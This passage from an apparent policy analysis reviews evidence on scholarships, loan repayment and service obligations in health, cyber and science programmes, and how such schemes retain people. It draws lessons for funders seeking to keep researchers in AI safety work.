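Most people who left the area where they had served did so within a year. After ten years fewer than one in five remained, but two-thirds still worked in some shortage area, and that share hardly changed after the third year. Only people who left the Corps early in the period can be followed for ten years, so the last row describes older intakes. People who left the Corps more recently seem to move away sooner. The 2014 version of the analysis, by Negrusa, Ghosh and Warner, had 49% in the same area after one year, six points more than the 2016 version.

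Retention is also counted from a later date for clinicians who like their post, because they can apply for more loan repayment in return for further service, and the count starts only when their last contract ends.

### Would they have stayed anyway?

Negrusa and colleagues compared the participants with 289,675 primary care clinicians who worked in shortage areas without money from the Corps. One year after they first appeared in the data, 94% of these clinicians were still in a shortage area and 89% were in the same area. After adjusting for age, sex, occupation and local conditions, participants were 39 percentage points less likely to be in the same area after a year, and 15 points less likely to be in any shortage area. The gap for any shortage area narrowed to about 8 points after five years and was 11 points after ten. Mental health clinicians showed no significant gap on that measure.

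The Lewin team reads the lower retention as a sign of success. If the Corps attracts people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, they will like shortage areas less than the people who went there without an award, and more of them will leave. The team estimates that 43 of every 100 physicians in the Corps came because of the award. If the other 57 stayed at the non-participants' rate of 94%, about 54 of them were still in a shortage area after a year. In total, 79 of the 100 were still in one, so the remaining 25 came from the 43 whom the award attracted, which means about 58% of that group stayed.

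Poor matching between clinicians and sites would also produce low retention, which weakens this reasoning. The starting point for measuring retention also differs between the two groups. For participants, it is the day the contract ends, when those who dislike the area are first free to leave. For non-participants, it is their first appearance in the Medicare data. For many that was 2005, the first year of the data, even if they had practised in the same town for twenty years. A gap in retention would therefore appear even if the Corps had recruited nobody new.

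The estimate of 43 in 100 comes from a separate calculation of how many more physicians a county has for each participant it hosts. The same method gives 79 in 100 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but only 26 in 100 when the data stop in 2011. Negrusa and colleagues link the rise to more generous awards after 2009. The estimate may also be unreliable, since adding three years of data tripled it.

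Their best comparison group is much smaller. It consists of some applicants whom the Corps judged eligible in 2013 and 2014 but did not fund, mainly because money was short. The team traced 324 of them in primary care, and by January 2015, 262 (81%) were working in shortage areas without the award. Applicants for loan repayment need an approved job in a shortage area before they apply, so many had already decided to work in one.

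From these records, the team calculated that unfunded applicants spent an average of 1.8 of the next two years in shortage areas, while participants spent almost all of that time there. The team calls this difference a 10% retention effect. But participants were under contract for those two years, so the comparison shows only that the contract kept people there while it lasted. Finding out whether it changed what they did afterwards would require following both groups for several more years.

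The estimated cost of an added year depends heavily on the comparison used. The team credits the Corps with a total of 12,505 extra years of work from 6,209 physicians, or about two years each. At the top award of $50,000 for two years, that is $25,000 per added year. If the award added only the 0.2 years found in the comparison with unfunded applicants, and nothing later, each added year cost $250,000. The first figure is probably too low because it leaves out renewed awards, and the second is probably too high because it assumes no lasting effect. The team says its totals should be treated with caution.

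### Scholars and loan repayers

Negrusa and colleagues did not report retention separately for scholarship holders and people in loan repayment. Scholarship holders were only 2,560 of the 28,388 entrants, or 9%, so the rates above mostly describe people who had finished training and found a job before they signed. An AI safety funder that binds students to a service obligation should not expect to match those rates.

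*Evaluating Retention in BCRS Programs* (Pathman, Konrad and colleagues, 2012), a survey for the Corps, did compare the two groups. (BCRS was the federal bureau that ran the Corps.) It asked clinicians who had been serving in 1998, 2005 and 2010 whether they had stayed at their service site and whether they still worked in a practice focused on underserved patients. It recommended that the Corps continue to put more of its money and awards into loan repayment than into scholarships. That fits the earlier finding that doctors who signed late were more likely to complete their service.

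According to the survey report, only 26% of clinicians who served in the 1980s and early 1990s stayed at their site for at least a month after their term ended. Short-term retention has risen since then.

### What 43 studies can and cannot show

In *Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas*, Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009) screened 10,495 articles for evaluations of schemes that pay health workers to serve where they are scarce. The 43 studies that met their criteria covered scholarships, loans with a service requirement, service-option loans, loan repayment and direct payments. All but nine were about American programmes.

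In a companion paper, *Designing financial-incentive programmes for return of medical service in underserved areas*, Bärnighausen and Bloom separate three kinds of evidence. "Results" are what happened to participants, "effects" are differences between participants and non-participants, and "impacts" are changes in a whole population, such as in the number of doctors per head. According to *Interventions for supporting nurse retention in rural and remote areas*, a review of earlier reviews, 17 of the 43 studies reported participants' retention, but only seven compared it with non-participants' retention. Six measured changes in a health system, and one measured patients' health.

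The studies that follow only participants cannot separate the effect of a scheme from the effect of who chooses to join it and is selected, and most comparisons with non-participants separate them only partly. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and specialty, but few data sets record how much someone wanted to work in a poor area before hearing of the scheme. Comparing participants with eligible applicants who missed out because the money ran short is the closest substitute for a lottery like New York University's, provided the funder did not rank the applicants and fund the best.

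### Why CyberCorps has no answer

GAO found that the CyberCorps surveys had response rates of 32% to 50%, so their results are consistent with a wide range of retention rates. Suppose 40 of 100 former scholars reply and 30 of them still work in government. Retention could then be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 60 still work in government, to 90%, if all of them do.

Federal personnel records would fill some of the gap without a survey. They would show which scholars still work for federal agencies, but not whether those who left moved to a state government, now defend a hospital's network, or have given up security work. In a figure covering 2025, people who lost their jobs when the government cut staff would look the same as people who chose to leave.

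Even a complete record would lack a comparison group. Universities could create one by keeping the names of finalists they would have funded if they had had more money, and tracking them alongside the scholars. Each university has only a handful of scholars a year, so universities would need to pool their lists and agree on how to rank applicants.

### Costly training with a short obligation

The US armed forces spend heavily on training cyber specialists, and until recently some required little service in return. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) covers interactive on-net operators, a role that U.S. Cyber Command considers critical. Their training and certification take from one to nearly three years and cost an estimated $220,000 to $500,000 per person, on the assumption that the cost is the same in each service.

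| Service | Obligation after training, 2022 | Training cost per guaranteed year |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and Air Force | 3 years | $73,000 to $167,000 |
| Army officers | About 1.9 years, by GAO's estimate | $117,000 to $266,000 |
| Marine Corps | No extra obligation; about 13 months left on the first contract | $203,000 to $462,000 |

The Army's service obligation was unclear as well as short. Its rules set an officer's service at three times the length of the course, but they did not list this training. Because the courses varied in length and had long breaks between them, career counsellors could not work out how much service officers owed. Army officials told GAO that some officers had completed a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and left the military soon after certification.

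GAO does not say how many did so and gives no retention rates for the four services. Staffing figures are weak evidence of the obligation's effect. Four of the six Marine Corps cyber fields were below 80% of authorised strength in 2021, while most fields in the other services were above that level, but Marine Corps officials blamed the shortfalls on slow security clearances and the difficulty of building a new career field.

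Longer obligations can also discourage people from applying. Army officials said two other cyber jobs attracted few applicants partly because the training added 36 months of service. One job was at 54% of its authorised strength, but the other was at 96%.

The Army figures also show how a broad measure can hide losses. The Army's main enlisted cyber specialty was 98% staffed in 2021, but its soldiers fill eight roles at Cyber Command, and three of the most valuable roles were critically short of people. An AI safety funder could make the same mistake by reporting that most of its alumni are "still in AI safety" when almost none still do the evaluations it set out to support.

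Since the audit, the Marine Corps has introduced a service obligation for this training, and the Army has written clear obligations into its rules. GAO lists all six of its recommendations as implemented. The update describes the new rules but includes no figures on whether operators now stay longer.

The services also pay people to stay, spending at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021. Army officials put the cost of replacing one certified operator at about $400,000 and the bonus at $92,000 over six years. On those figures, the bonus pays for itself only if at least 23% of the people who take it would otherwise have left. Among Army captains offered bonuses in 2007, 77% already meant to stay. If cyber operators are similar, the bonus would break even only if it persuaded all of the other 23% to stay.

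### What else keeps people

When the obligation ends, the debt drops out of the buyout formula, leaving only pay and the value of the work. In the earlier example, the scholar with the frontier-lab offer would stay during service only if the government work was worth $147,000 a year to them. Afterwards, that figure rises to $210,000, the full pay gap. A scholar whose best offer is an ordinary security job would need to value the work at about $39,000 a year to stay.

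A higher salary closes part of the gap, but it goes to everyone, including those who would have stayed without it. In Negrusa, Ghosh and Warner's 2014 model of how clinicians choose where to work, a change in pay has less effect on where people go when they differ more in how much they like a place. If researchers differ widely in how much they like government testing work, a $20,000 raise will change the decisions of only the few who are close to undecided.

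Of the clinicians who finished their service in health centres, 30.7% were in the same area ten years later, compared with 19.0% of all participants. They were only slightly more likely to be in any shortage area. A good workplace may therefore help the employer keep staff more than it helps the field keep them. But clinicians choose where they serve, and those drawn to health centres may have cared more about poor patients from the start. Participants at Indian Health Service sites also stayed in shortage areas at higher rates, though some may still have been bound by that agency's own loan repayment contracts.

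Pathman and colleagues urged the Corps to match clinicians to sites more carefully and to prefer people committed to its mission. They also suggested that it explore favouring older and married clinicians, who tended to stay longer. Selecting researchers by age or marriage would be unfair and could be illegal, but making awards later in a career would bring some of the same benefit.

**Colleagues.** The Lewin records contain nothing about managers or co-workers, so the analysis could not test their effect. Both may matter more in a small research field than in a clinic. If the head of a five-person evaluation team moves to a lab and two colleagues follow, the remaining two have lost most of their reason for joining and may leave as well, whether or not they once signed a contract.

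The evidence does not show which of these matters most. *Health professional retention in underserved areas* (Rowan, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier findings as mixed, even for the Corps, which researchers have followed for decades. An AI safety funder could learn more by asking all recipients, whether they leave or stay, what they are doing next and why.

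## What obligations do to research careers and research output

Retention figures weight every year of work equally. That is roughly fair for a clinic, where a doctor who stays another year sees another year's patients, but a year of research may produce a finding a whole field uses, or nothing anyone uses. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 doctors who had reached the interview stage for a research programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. After their training, 14% published nothing and about two-thirds never won an NIH grant, while seven won Nobel Prizes.

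A contract can specify the employer, the hours and, loosely, the topic, but it cannot require a good idea. NIH repays the student loans of some scientists outside the agency, who must do at least 20 hours a week of research relevant to its mission (NIH, 2026), but a dull project can meet those terms. Research topics also change. NIH has a similar program for its own staff, and participants may avoid penalties if their research area changes and stops being eligible, according to Mathematica's evaluation. An alignment funder would need a clause like that, because a contract that named one method could be out of date before the student graduated.

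Young researchers also learn which problems are worth a year's work largely by watching someone who chooses well, so an obligation that decides where they work also decides who teaches them. Two groups show how much this can matter. The threat of military service pushed American doctors into one of the best laboratories in the world, while visa rules sent foreign scientists home regardless of the state of the laboratories there.

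### Doctors who owed military service

During the Vietnam War, the US military drafted about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. About 700 doctors, dentists and other health workers could instead serve in the Public Health Service, including at NIH. NIH's Associate Training Program took young doctors for two years, with a possible third, and their time counted as military service. People later called them the "Yellow Berets", a joke about avoiding the war.

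The fellows did research under NIH scientists. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at NIH, thought it important that they chose their own problems and were not servants to their supervisors. NIH ran evening science courses for them, and its hospital had patient wards next to laboratories.

Some of them would probably never have tried research without the draft. Anthony Fauci, who later ran NIH's infectious disease institute, recalled, "I came down to the NIH because I didn't have any choice". He thought he would otherwise have practised medicine in Manhattan.

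Evaluators of service schemes rarely have records of rejected applicants. In 2015 an NIH archivist found index cards for finalists the programme had interviewed but rejected, in boxes that historians thought NIH had destroyed. Researchers could therefore compare 1,929 fellows with 1,146 unsuccessful finalists who applied between 1965 and 1975, and follow both groups until most were near the end of their careers.

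| Outcome | Fellows | Unsuccessful finalists |
|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in academia | 76% | 57% |
| First job after training was mainly research | 69% | 46% |
| Articles published after training | 77.7 | 37.2 |
| Patents | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| NIH grants won | $11.3 million | $4.0 million |

These gaps exist partly because NIH chose stronger applicants. Applicants with at least two student publications were 20% more likely to get a place than those with none. To adjust for this, the team estimated each applicant's chance of selection from their medical school, internship hospital, honours and publications, then gave more weight to those whose outcome was unlikely. A fellow who had a 25% chance of selection counts as roughly four people, to represent similar applicants whom NIH rejected.

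With these weights, the fellows' lead in publications fell from 93% to 68%, and their lead in taking a research job as their first job fell from 23 percentage points to about 17. Azoulay and colleagues describe the fellows as twice as likely to choose a research job, but that is the difference in odds, and the probability rises from roughly 46% to 63%.

The method works only if the records contain everything interviewers used to choose fellows. The team gives two reasons to think they come close. First, the effect was just as large among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, about whom interviewers had little information. Second, the fellows went on to do a different kind of research, with 26% of their articles using molecular biology techniques, compared with 16% for the others. It is hard to see how interviewers could have selected for that. The programme very probably changed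 careers, but some of the 68% may still reflect qualities that interviewers noticed and nobody wrote down.

The study compares two years at NIH with whatever the unsuccessful finalists did instead. It does not measure the effect of owing service, because most doctors in both groups faced the draft. The unsuccessful finalists generally served elsewhere, and only one doctor in the whole sample appears to have served in Vietnam. Many unsuccessful finalists also trained in research at universities, so fellows spent only about seven months longer in training overall.

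About three in ten fellows stayed for a third year, although only two were required. Over their careers, those who stayed published 106% more than the unsuccessful finalists, compared with 49% more for fellows who left after two years. The extra year of training may have helped, but by then NIH's scientists knew which fellows were good and may have kept the best.

The programme depended on the draft for its popularity. NIH could not fill its places in the year after the 1973 peace agreement, and the number of fellows fell from 229 in 1973 to 108 in 1976. The benefit seems to have shrunk too. The adjusted lead in publications fell from about 77% for people who applied between 1970 and 1972 to about 15% for those who applied between 1973 and 1975, and the 15% lead could be due to chance. The team suggests that other medical schools had built up good research training by then, or that the applicants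 were weaker.

A private funder cannot offer researchers a way to avoid the draft, as NIH could. The nearest equivalent in AI is a CyberCorps scholar, who already owes the government service and needs somewhere to do it. If the US government's AI testing centre offered these scholars supervised research posts, it might find a few people who had never considered a career in evaluation research. It would need enough experienced researchers to supervise them, and NIH had many.

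### Scientists whose visas sent them home

The Fulbright Foreign Student Program, which the State Department mainly funds, pays for foreigners to study in the United States. Its students must leave when they finish, though they may stay up to five more years for a postdoctoral post and practical training. They cannot come back for a job until they have spent two years at home, where they may work for any employer. The two-year rule is harder to escape than a debt, because a company cannot pay it off and the government rarely grants waivers.

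Kahn and MacGarvie (2012), in *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation in Science*, identified 244 Fulbright students who had earned American doctorates in science or engineering, mostly in the 1990s. They paired each with a foreign student from the same university department who was free to stay in the United States. Where possible, the two also had the same adviser, similar graduation dates and the same region of origin. They left out students whose dissertations included thanks to their own government for funding, since those students often had to go home as well. They used web searches and publication records to follow all 488 people until 2007.

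Kahn and MacGarvie found that 77% of the Fulbright scientists had spent some time in their home country since the doctorate, compared with 36% of the comparison scientists. The Fulbright scientists also stayed much longer than the rule required, averaging about six years at home over nine to ten years, compared with 2.7 for the comparison group. Going home early may have made it harder to leave again. But people who already planned to return had less reason to refuse a Fulbright, so selection must explain some of the difference.

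The effect on research depended on how rich the home country was. The table shows how many more or fewer articles Fulbright scientists published than similar scientists who were free to stay. In the sciences, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory.

| Home country's income per person, ranked among all countries | All articles | As first author | As last author |
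|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −50% | −50% | −82% |
| 50th percentile | −34% | −28% | −59% |
| 75th percentile | −17% | −2% | −18% |
| 90th percentile | −5% | +17% | +21% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The drop in last-author articles in poorer countries suggests that scientists there found it especially hard to set up their own laboratories.

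Averaging over all countries hides this pattern. Fulbright scientists published about 22% fewer articles on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and the gap fell to about 6% once Kahn and MacGarvie accounted for each person's publications as a student. A funder who looked only at the average might conclude that the obligation did no harm.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. Fulbright selectors choose on merit, which would favour Fulbright students, but the selectors may pass over brilliant applicants who seem unlikely to go home. Very strong students can often get university funding with no conditions, and may refuse a grant that limits where they can live. Controlling for student publications weakened some results for countries in the middle of the income range but left the overall pattern in place.

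Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, used the visa rule to separate the effect of location from the effect of who chooses to leave. They again found a large loss of output for researchers in poor countries and none for those in rich ones.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the funder wants. Fulbright scientists published 76% more articles with an author in their home country than the comparison group did, and 48% fewer with an author in the United States. A government trying to build up its own universities would welcome that, even if its scientists published less in total. A foundation that wants safer AI models doesn't care where the work happens, so it would lose from any fall in total output.

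### Paying NIH back by doing research

NIH has two schemes that provide money in return for research. Its National Research Service Awards, which began in the 1970s, support students and postdoctoral researchers. A postdoctoral fellow owes a month of health-related research or teaching for each month of support in the first year. Months on the fellowship after that count as service, so someone who stays for two years owes nothing. A fellow who leaves after one year can do the year of service at almost any employer, including a company, or repay the money with interest.

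This obligation is very light. A fellow who likes the laboratory may hardly notice it, because the work that fulfills it is the work the fellow came to do. But it can still lower the fellow's earnings. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) cites research finding that biomedical scientists who took a postdoctoral post earned less over their lives than those who skipped it.

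Heggeness and colleagues studied people who applied for the main postdoctoral fellowship from 1996 to 2008 and tracked their later grants through 2015. They focused on the R01, the large grant that usually marks a biomedical scientist's independence. Of the 9,276 funded applicants in their main sample, 20.4% later won an R01 or its equivalent, compared with 12.2% of the 5,000 unfunded ones. When they matched funded and unfunded applicants with similar review scores and backgrounds, the gap shrank to between 2.6 and 4.6 percentage points. Fellowships also raised the chance of winning any NIH research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 points.

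At that rate, NIH had to award between 22 and 38 fellowships to produce one more scientist with an R01. The average award cost about $49,000 in 2008, so each extra R01 holder cost between $1.1 million and $1.9 million, or more if that average covers only one year of a longer fellowship. This calculation leaves out scientists who did good work without NIH grants, for example in companies.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line would seem a better test than matching. If NIH funded applications strictly in order of score, the last applicant funded and the first refused would be almost identical, so any later difference between them would come from the fellowship. An earlier study used this method and found that the fellowship raised publications by 20% over the next five years.

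Heggeness and colleagues argue that funding decisions do not follow scores closely enough to compare applicants just above and below the funding line. Reviewers score each application, but staff at the NIH institute concerned then weigh it against the institute's priorities, and the director decides. About one applicant in eight received a decision that did not follow the scores, and in some rounds it was one in five. Staff thought the people funded out of order were a better fit, so these people may differ from applicants with similar scores in ways that affect their careers. Matching has a similar weakness because it can only account for differences that appear in the records.

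*Early-career setback and future career impact* compared scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one, and found that the near misses later performed better. The near misses had each received $0.29 million less NIH money over the first five years, but the gap had closed by the second five. Some may have worked harder after the rejection, or the weaker ones may have given up research and dropped out of the comparison. In either case, a small difference in outcomes between applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff can understate the effect of the money.

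Neither method isolates the effect of the payback rule. Funded applicants received money, prestige and an obligation together, and many unfunded applicants found postdoctoral posts on other people's grants. The results are good evidence that early research money keeps people in research, but very weak evidence that the obligation does.

NIH's other design, loan repayment, pays up to $100,000 of a scientist's student debt in exchange for a two-year commitment to research. Applicants from outside the agency must do their research at a non-profit or government institution. The program is meant to keep scientists from leaving for better pay in industry or private medical practice, according to NIH's *Loan Repayment Programs*.

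In the 2026 financial year, NIH funded 1,434 of 1,730 applications, at about $69,500 each. This 83% success rate makes it difficult to compare applicants just above and below the funding line, because only 296 applications failed and they were probably the weakest. Applicants must also already be doing research, so NIH, like the National Health Service Corps, may be paying many people to stay where they are.

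In the earlier buyout example, the average award would nearly cover the two-year pay gap of $78,360 between the government job and the ordinary security job, but only a sixth of the gap with a frontier lab.

### Serving in the funder's own laboratories

Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) runs many of the country's public research institutes and pays for young scientists' doctorates, often at leading universities abroad. In return, they work as researchers in Singapore for several years. The Fulbright rule also requires scholars to spend time in a particular country, but it doesn't require them to work in research there.

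Singapore is now one of the world's richest countries, so the Fulbright results suggest that sending scientists back there would reduce their output little or not at all. That evidence comes from other rich countries, since Kahn and MacGarvie's sample included no Fulbright scientists from Singapore and only one comparison scientist from there. Rich countries can also lack strong research groups in some fields, so a scholar who spent five years on a narrow topic abroad may return to an institute where nobody else works on it.

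The US Defense Department's SMART scholarship links each student to a defence laboratory or office from the start, through summer internships and a promised job. Students can find out early whether they like the place, and a supervisor can see their work before they start full-time. Many of the jobs are in engineering, so SMART is less comparable to a research career than A*STAR's scholarships are.

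Public figures on completion and retention are hard to find for both schemes, and would be of limited use here because a scientist can finish a bond on time and produce very little. A better test would use Kahn and MacGarvie's method and pair each bonded scientist with someone from the same doctoral programme who was free to go anywhere.

In both schemes the funder is also the employer, so it has a reason to care about the quality of the work. But unlike CyberCorps scholars, these scholars have few other places to serve their obligation. An A*STAR scholar whose institute has closed a research programme may have to choose between an unrelated project and a very large debt.

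### Where the years are spent and under whom

The Yellow Berets and the Fulbright scientists both owed about two years, but the obligation affected their careers for much longer. Neither result is much evidence about the size of a penalty. The doctors did well because they had to work in a place full of excellent researchers with money and time, while the Fulbright scientists from poorer countries did badly because they had to leave that kind of place.

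This affects how many researcher-years a scholarship adds. In the earlier example, 100 scholars served 188 years, of which 120 would have happened anyway, so the scholarship added 68. But the 60 people who would have done the work anyway might have done it at better-equipped organisations than the contract allows. If the qualifying employers lower everyone's output by 36%, the 188 years produce about as much as the 120 would have, and the scholarship adds nothing. Fulbright scientists from middle-income countries published 34% less. That figure covers their careers since the doctorate and is only a rough guide, but a loss of that size would mean the scholarship added the equivalent of about four years instead of 68.

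An alignment researcher may need access to capable models, a great deal of computing power and colleagues who know when a result is wrong. Most service contracts would accept a job as the only AI specialist in a government department that provides none of these, but would exclude a job at a frontier lab, which would provide all of them. A funder could therefore set conditions on the post as well as on the employer, such as a named supervisor with a research record, a minimum computing budget, and at least two colleagues working on similar problems.

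Sending recipients to a few strong groups might also work better than spreading them out. NIH had 229 fellows in 1973, most on one campus, where they learned from each other as well as from their supervisors. Azoulay and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from mentors, peers, new skills or the prestige of having been there. They also warn that the draft concentrated an unusual amount of talent, and that nobody knows how far a programme can dilute it before the benefit fades.

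NIH interviewed applicants to match them with a laboratory and mentor before they started, and a funder could do the same before anyone signs a contract. Some matches will fail because the supervisor leaves or teaches badly, so the contract should let a recipient move to another approved supervisor and keep credit for time already served.

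## Choosing people for commitment without binding them

A funder that interviews applicants as carefully as NIH did might not need a contract to keep them. Without one, recipients who leave owe nothing, so the scheme depends on how well the funder can predict who will stay.

### What a funder can ask for

A test of commitment is useful only if committed people pass it more often than people who just want the money.

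A statement of purpose is the easiest evidence of commitment to fake, because an applicant can read the funder's website and write a moving essay in an evening, or have a language model write one in a minute. The essay can still reveal ignorance, since an applicant who can't name an open problem in evaluation research has probably not thought about spending ten years on one.

Past sacrifices are much harder to fake than statements of commitment. A student who turned down a well-paid technology internship to spend the summer replicating a safety paper probably did so before knowing that the fellowship existed. But this test favours students who could afford to turn down the pay.

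A referee may have watched the applicant work for a year or more, but usually wants the applicant to win and may not know their plans. Referees are more useful when the funder asks them for facts, such as what the applicant did after an experiment failed.

A paid trial project is expensive to run, but it is hard to fake because the applicant has to do the work. It is weaker evidence of long-term commitment, since an ambitious person can work hard for three months to win five years of funding.

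A pledge with no penalty does not deter applicants who plan to break it. It can even screen out the wrong people, if scrupulous applicants refuse to sign because they are unsure about the future while careless ones sign at once.

### How much screening changes

Suppose 100 people apply for a fellowship, and 30 of them would stay in the field if they got it. The funder's screen passes 80% of those 30 and 40% of the other 70, which is 24 people who would stay and 28 who would not. So 46% of the 52 people who pass would stay.

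If each award costs $126,000, as in the earlier CyberCorps example, funding all 100 applicants would cost $420,000 for each person who stays. Funding only the 52 who pass the screen would cost $273,000 for each person who stays. The screen also rejects six people who would have stayed.

The table shows what happens when the figures change.

| Applicants who would stay | Share of them who pass | Share of the others who pass | People passed, of 100 | Share of those passed who would stay |
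|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 40% | 52 | 46% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 31 | 77% |
| 30% | 80% | 70% | 73 | 33% |
| 10% | 80% | 40% | 44 | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 72 | 89% |

How much the screen helps depends mostly on the ratio between the two pass rates. In the first row, committed applicants are twice as likely to pass, so the odds that a funded person will stay double from 3:7 to 6:7. If uncommitted applicants learn what selectors want to hear and 70% of them pass, the screen raises the share of funded people who stay by only three percentage points. It also adds little when nearly everyone would stay anyway. When very few would stay, most awards still go to people who leave.

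A screen helps less if too few applicants pass it to fill the awards. With 60 awards to give, the funder would have to take eight people who failed it, and only one of them would be likely to stay. The share of recipients who stay would fall from 46% to 42%.

A second test can help a great deal. Suppose the funder pays each of the 52 people $10,000 for a trial project, and 22 of the 24 committed people pass, along with 8 of the 28 others. Then 73% of the remaining 30 would stay. The trials cost $520,000, and the funder avoids making 22 awards worth about $2.8 million. The gain would be smaller if the people who wrote misleading applications were also good at passing trials.

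Even an accurate screen may add few researchers to the field. Suppose 20 of the 30 committed applicants would have found another way in without the fellowship. Those 20 are the most likely to have made past sacrifices, so a screen based on sacrifices might pass 18 of them and 6 of the other 10. The share who stay is still 46%, but the 52 awards add only 6 researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field, or 11.5% of those funded. Without a screen, 100 awards would have added 10, or 10%, so the screen barely raises the share.

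### How CyberCorps checks commitment

By law, a CyberCorps scholar must demonstrate a commitment to a career in improving the security of information technology. When GAO asked how the programme checks this for its 2022 audit, OPM officials and the professors who run it said that universities confirm the applicant's academic major. The university passes the major to OPM, which records it in a database. GAO rated the requirement as fully met.

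A student's major is a very poor test of commitment, because the law separately requires scholars to be enrolled in an eligible degree. Every eligible student therefore passes, including one who plans to work for a bank, so the test does not change the share who would stay.

Some universities look further to protect their placement records, as Crawford's interviews showed, but the official check doesn't require it.

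### Recruiting health workers in Zambia

Funders often worry that advertising good careers will attract ambitious people who care less about the work. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested this when Zambia's government created a new job, the community health assistant, in 2010. The assistants visit rural households, treat simple illnesses and refer people to clinics. The government wanted two assistants for each of 167 communities.

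The researchers randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. Half the districts got a poster that read "gain skills and boost your career" and listed better-paid posts that workers could move up to, such as nurse. The other half got one that read "Want to serve your community?" Entry requirements were the same. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences in their work should come from who had applied.

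The team measured prosociality (concern for other people's welfare) by asking applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and how closely they identified with it. Both answers are easy to fake, and applicants gave them on the day of their job interview.

| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' average exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Applicants aiming for a higher-ranked health job | 25% | 19% |
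| Applicants' prosociality score | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Exam score of those chosen | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Those chosen who were aiming for a higher-ranked job | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality score of those chosen | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster seemed to attract applicants who were less prosocial on average, though that difference could be due to chance. The poster made no difference to how prosocial the people hired were. Local panels gave most weight to exam results, and the strongest candidates were about equally prosocial under either poster. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that people with good exam results could earn more elsewhere, so they are unlikely to apply for a village health job unless they care about it.

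Recruits from the career-poster districts made 29% more household visits over 18 months than those from the community-poster districts, about 94 more each, and held nearly twice as many community meetings. Births at health centres rose by 30% relative to the other districts. The share of young children who were underweight was about five percentage points below the 21% in the other districts, although that result is on the edge of statistical significance.

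The career-minded recruits were no quicker to leave. The assistants owed the government one year of work after their training, and anyone who left early had to repay a month's wages for each month not worked. After that year, about 82% of both groups were still reporting visits. Some of the other 18% may have stopped reporting because their phones broke or the rainy season cut them off. The ministry made assistants wait two years before applying for higher posts, so nobody could have left for a promotion by then. By 2019, only 5 of the original 307 had applied for the training that leads to promotion.

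An AI safety funder can't assume the same result. Just over half of the Zambians qualified for the job had no paid work, while a good machine learning graduate may have several offers. The promotions on the poster were also within the same health service, so an ambitious recruit had a reason to stay. An ambitious safety researcher may see a product team at a frontier lab as the next step up. A funder copying the career poster would do better to advertise careers inside the field, such as leading an evaluation team.

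The experiment also suggests that selection panels have limits. Ashraf and colleagues found that the measured traits that best predicted household visits explained only 44% of the gap between the two groups. The rest came from qualities that nobody had measured. A funder can therefore change whom it recruits by rewording an advertisement, in ways that a more thorough interview might not.

### Teach For America and the people near the line

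Teach For America, an American non-profit, recruits new graduates to teach for two years in poor districts. The districts pay them an ordinary salary, so they have no scholarship to repay. In 2010 more than 46,000 people applied for just over 4,000 places.

The organisation uses most of the instruments described above. Applicants send a letter of intent and a CV. The best then give a sample lesson, join a group discussion, do a written exercise, have a personal interview and supply references. Selectors score seven qualities, including perseverance and commitment to the organisation's mission. From 2007, they combined these into one score, weighted by how well each quality had predicted pupils' progress. The organisation keeps the weights and some of the indicators secret so that applicants can't game them. But it chose the weights to find good teachers, who may not be the ones who stay.

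Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, used the score to measure how serving affected people's later careers, by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The organisation had no official cutoff and worked down the ranking until it had filled its places, so Dobbie and Fryer estimated the cutoff from the admissions data. Interviewers could not push a favourite above the cutoff because they did not know where it would fall.

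They surveyed the 2007 applicants about a year after the two-year commitment ended. Serving had made people 43.3 percentage points more likely to work in education and 36.5 points more likely to work in a school. The 43.3-point estimate comes from a gap of roughly 16 points between people on either side of the line. The calculation scales that gap up because being above the line raised the chance of serving by only about 36 points, partly because some people turned down their offers.

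Only 31.2% of the 2007 applicants answered the survey. The response rate did not jump at the cutoff, but those who replied may still differ from those who did not. A year is also a short time, and some former members may simply have stayed in the same classroom. Applicants from 2003 to 2006 were also more likely to be in education if they had served, although that finding comes from a weaker method.

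The people on either side of the cutoff had passed nearly the same tests, so the difference in their careers came from doing the work. Dobbie and Fryer say that the vast majority of applicants would not have gone into teaching without the programme. The 30% who would stay in the earlier example is therefore not a fixed number. A year of supervised evaluation work might turn a mild interest into a career, but a funder that accepts only people who are already devoted would not learn whether it does.

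### The Hertz pledge

The Hertz Fellowship pays for American doctorates in the applied sciences, mathematics and engineering. The businessman John Hertz set up the foundation behind it, which gave its first undergraduate scholarships in 1957 and switched to graduate fellowships in 1963. The physicist Edward Teller helped devise the selection policies and interviewed hundreds of applicants, according to the foundation's *50th Anniversary Book* (2013). An award lasts up to five years and is worth up to $250,000.

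Before receiving a Hertz Fellowship, each fellow makes a moral commitment to make their skills available to the United States in a national emergency. The Hertz Foundation's *Who can apply* describes this commitment as non-binding and "not a contractual obligation". Each fellow decides whether the country faces a serious enough challenge and whether they can help. The foundation does not define an emergency or tell fellows when one has begun.

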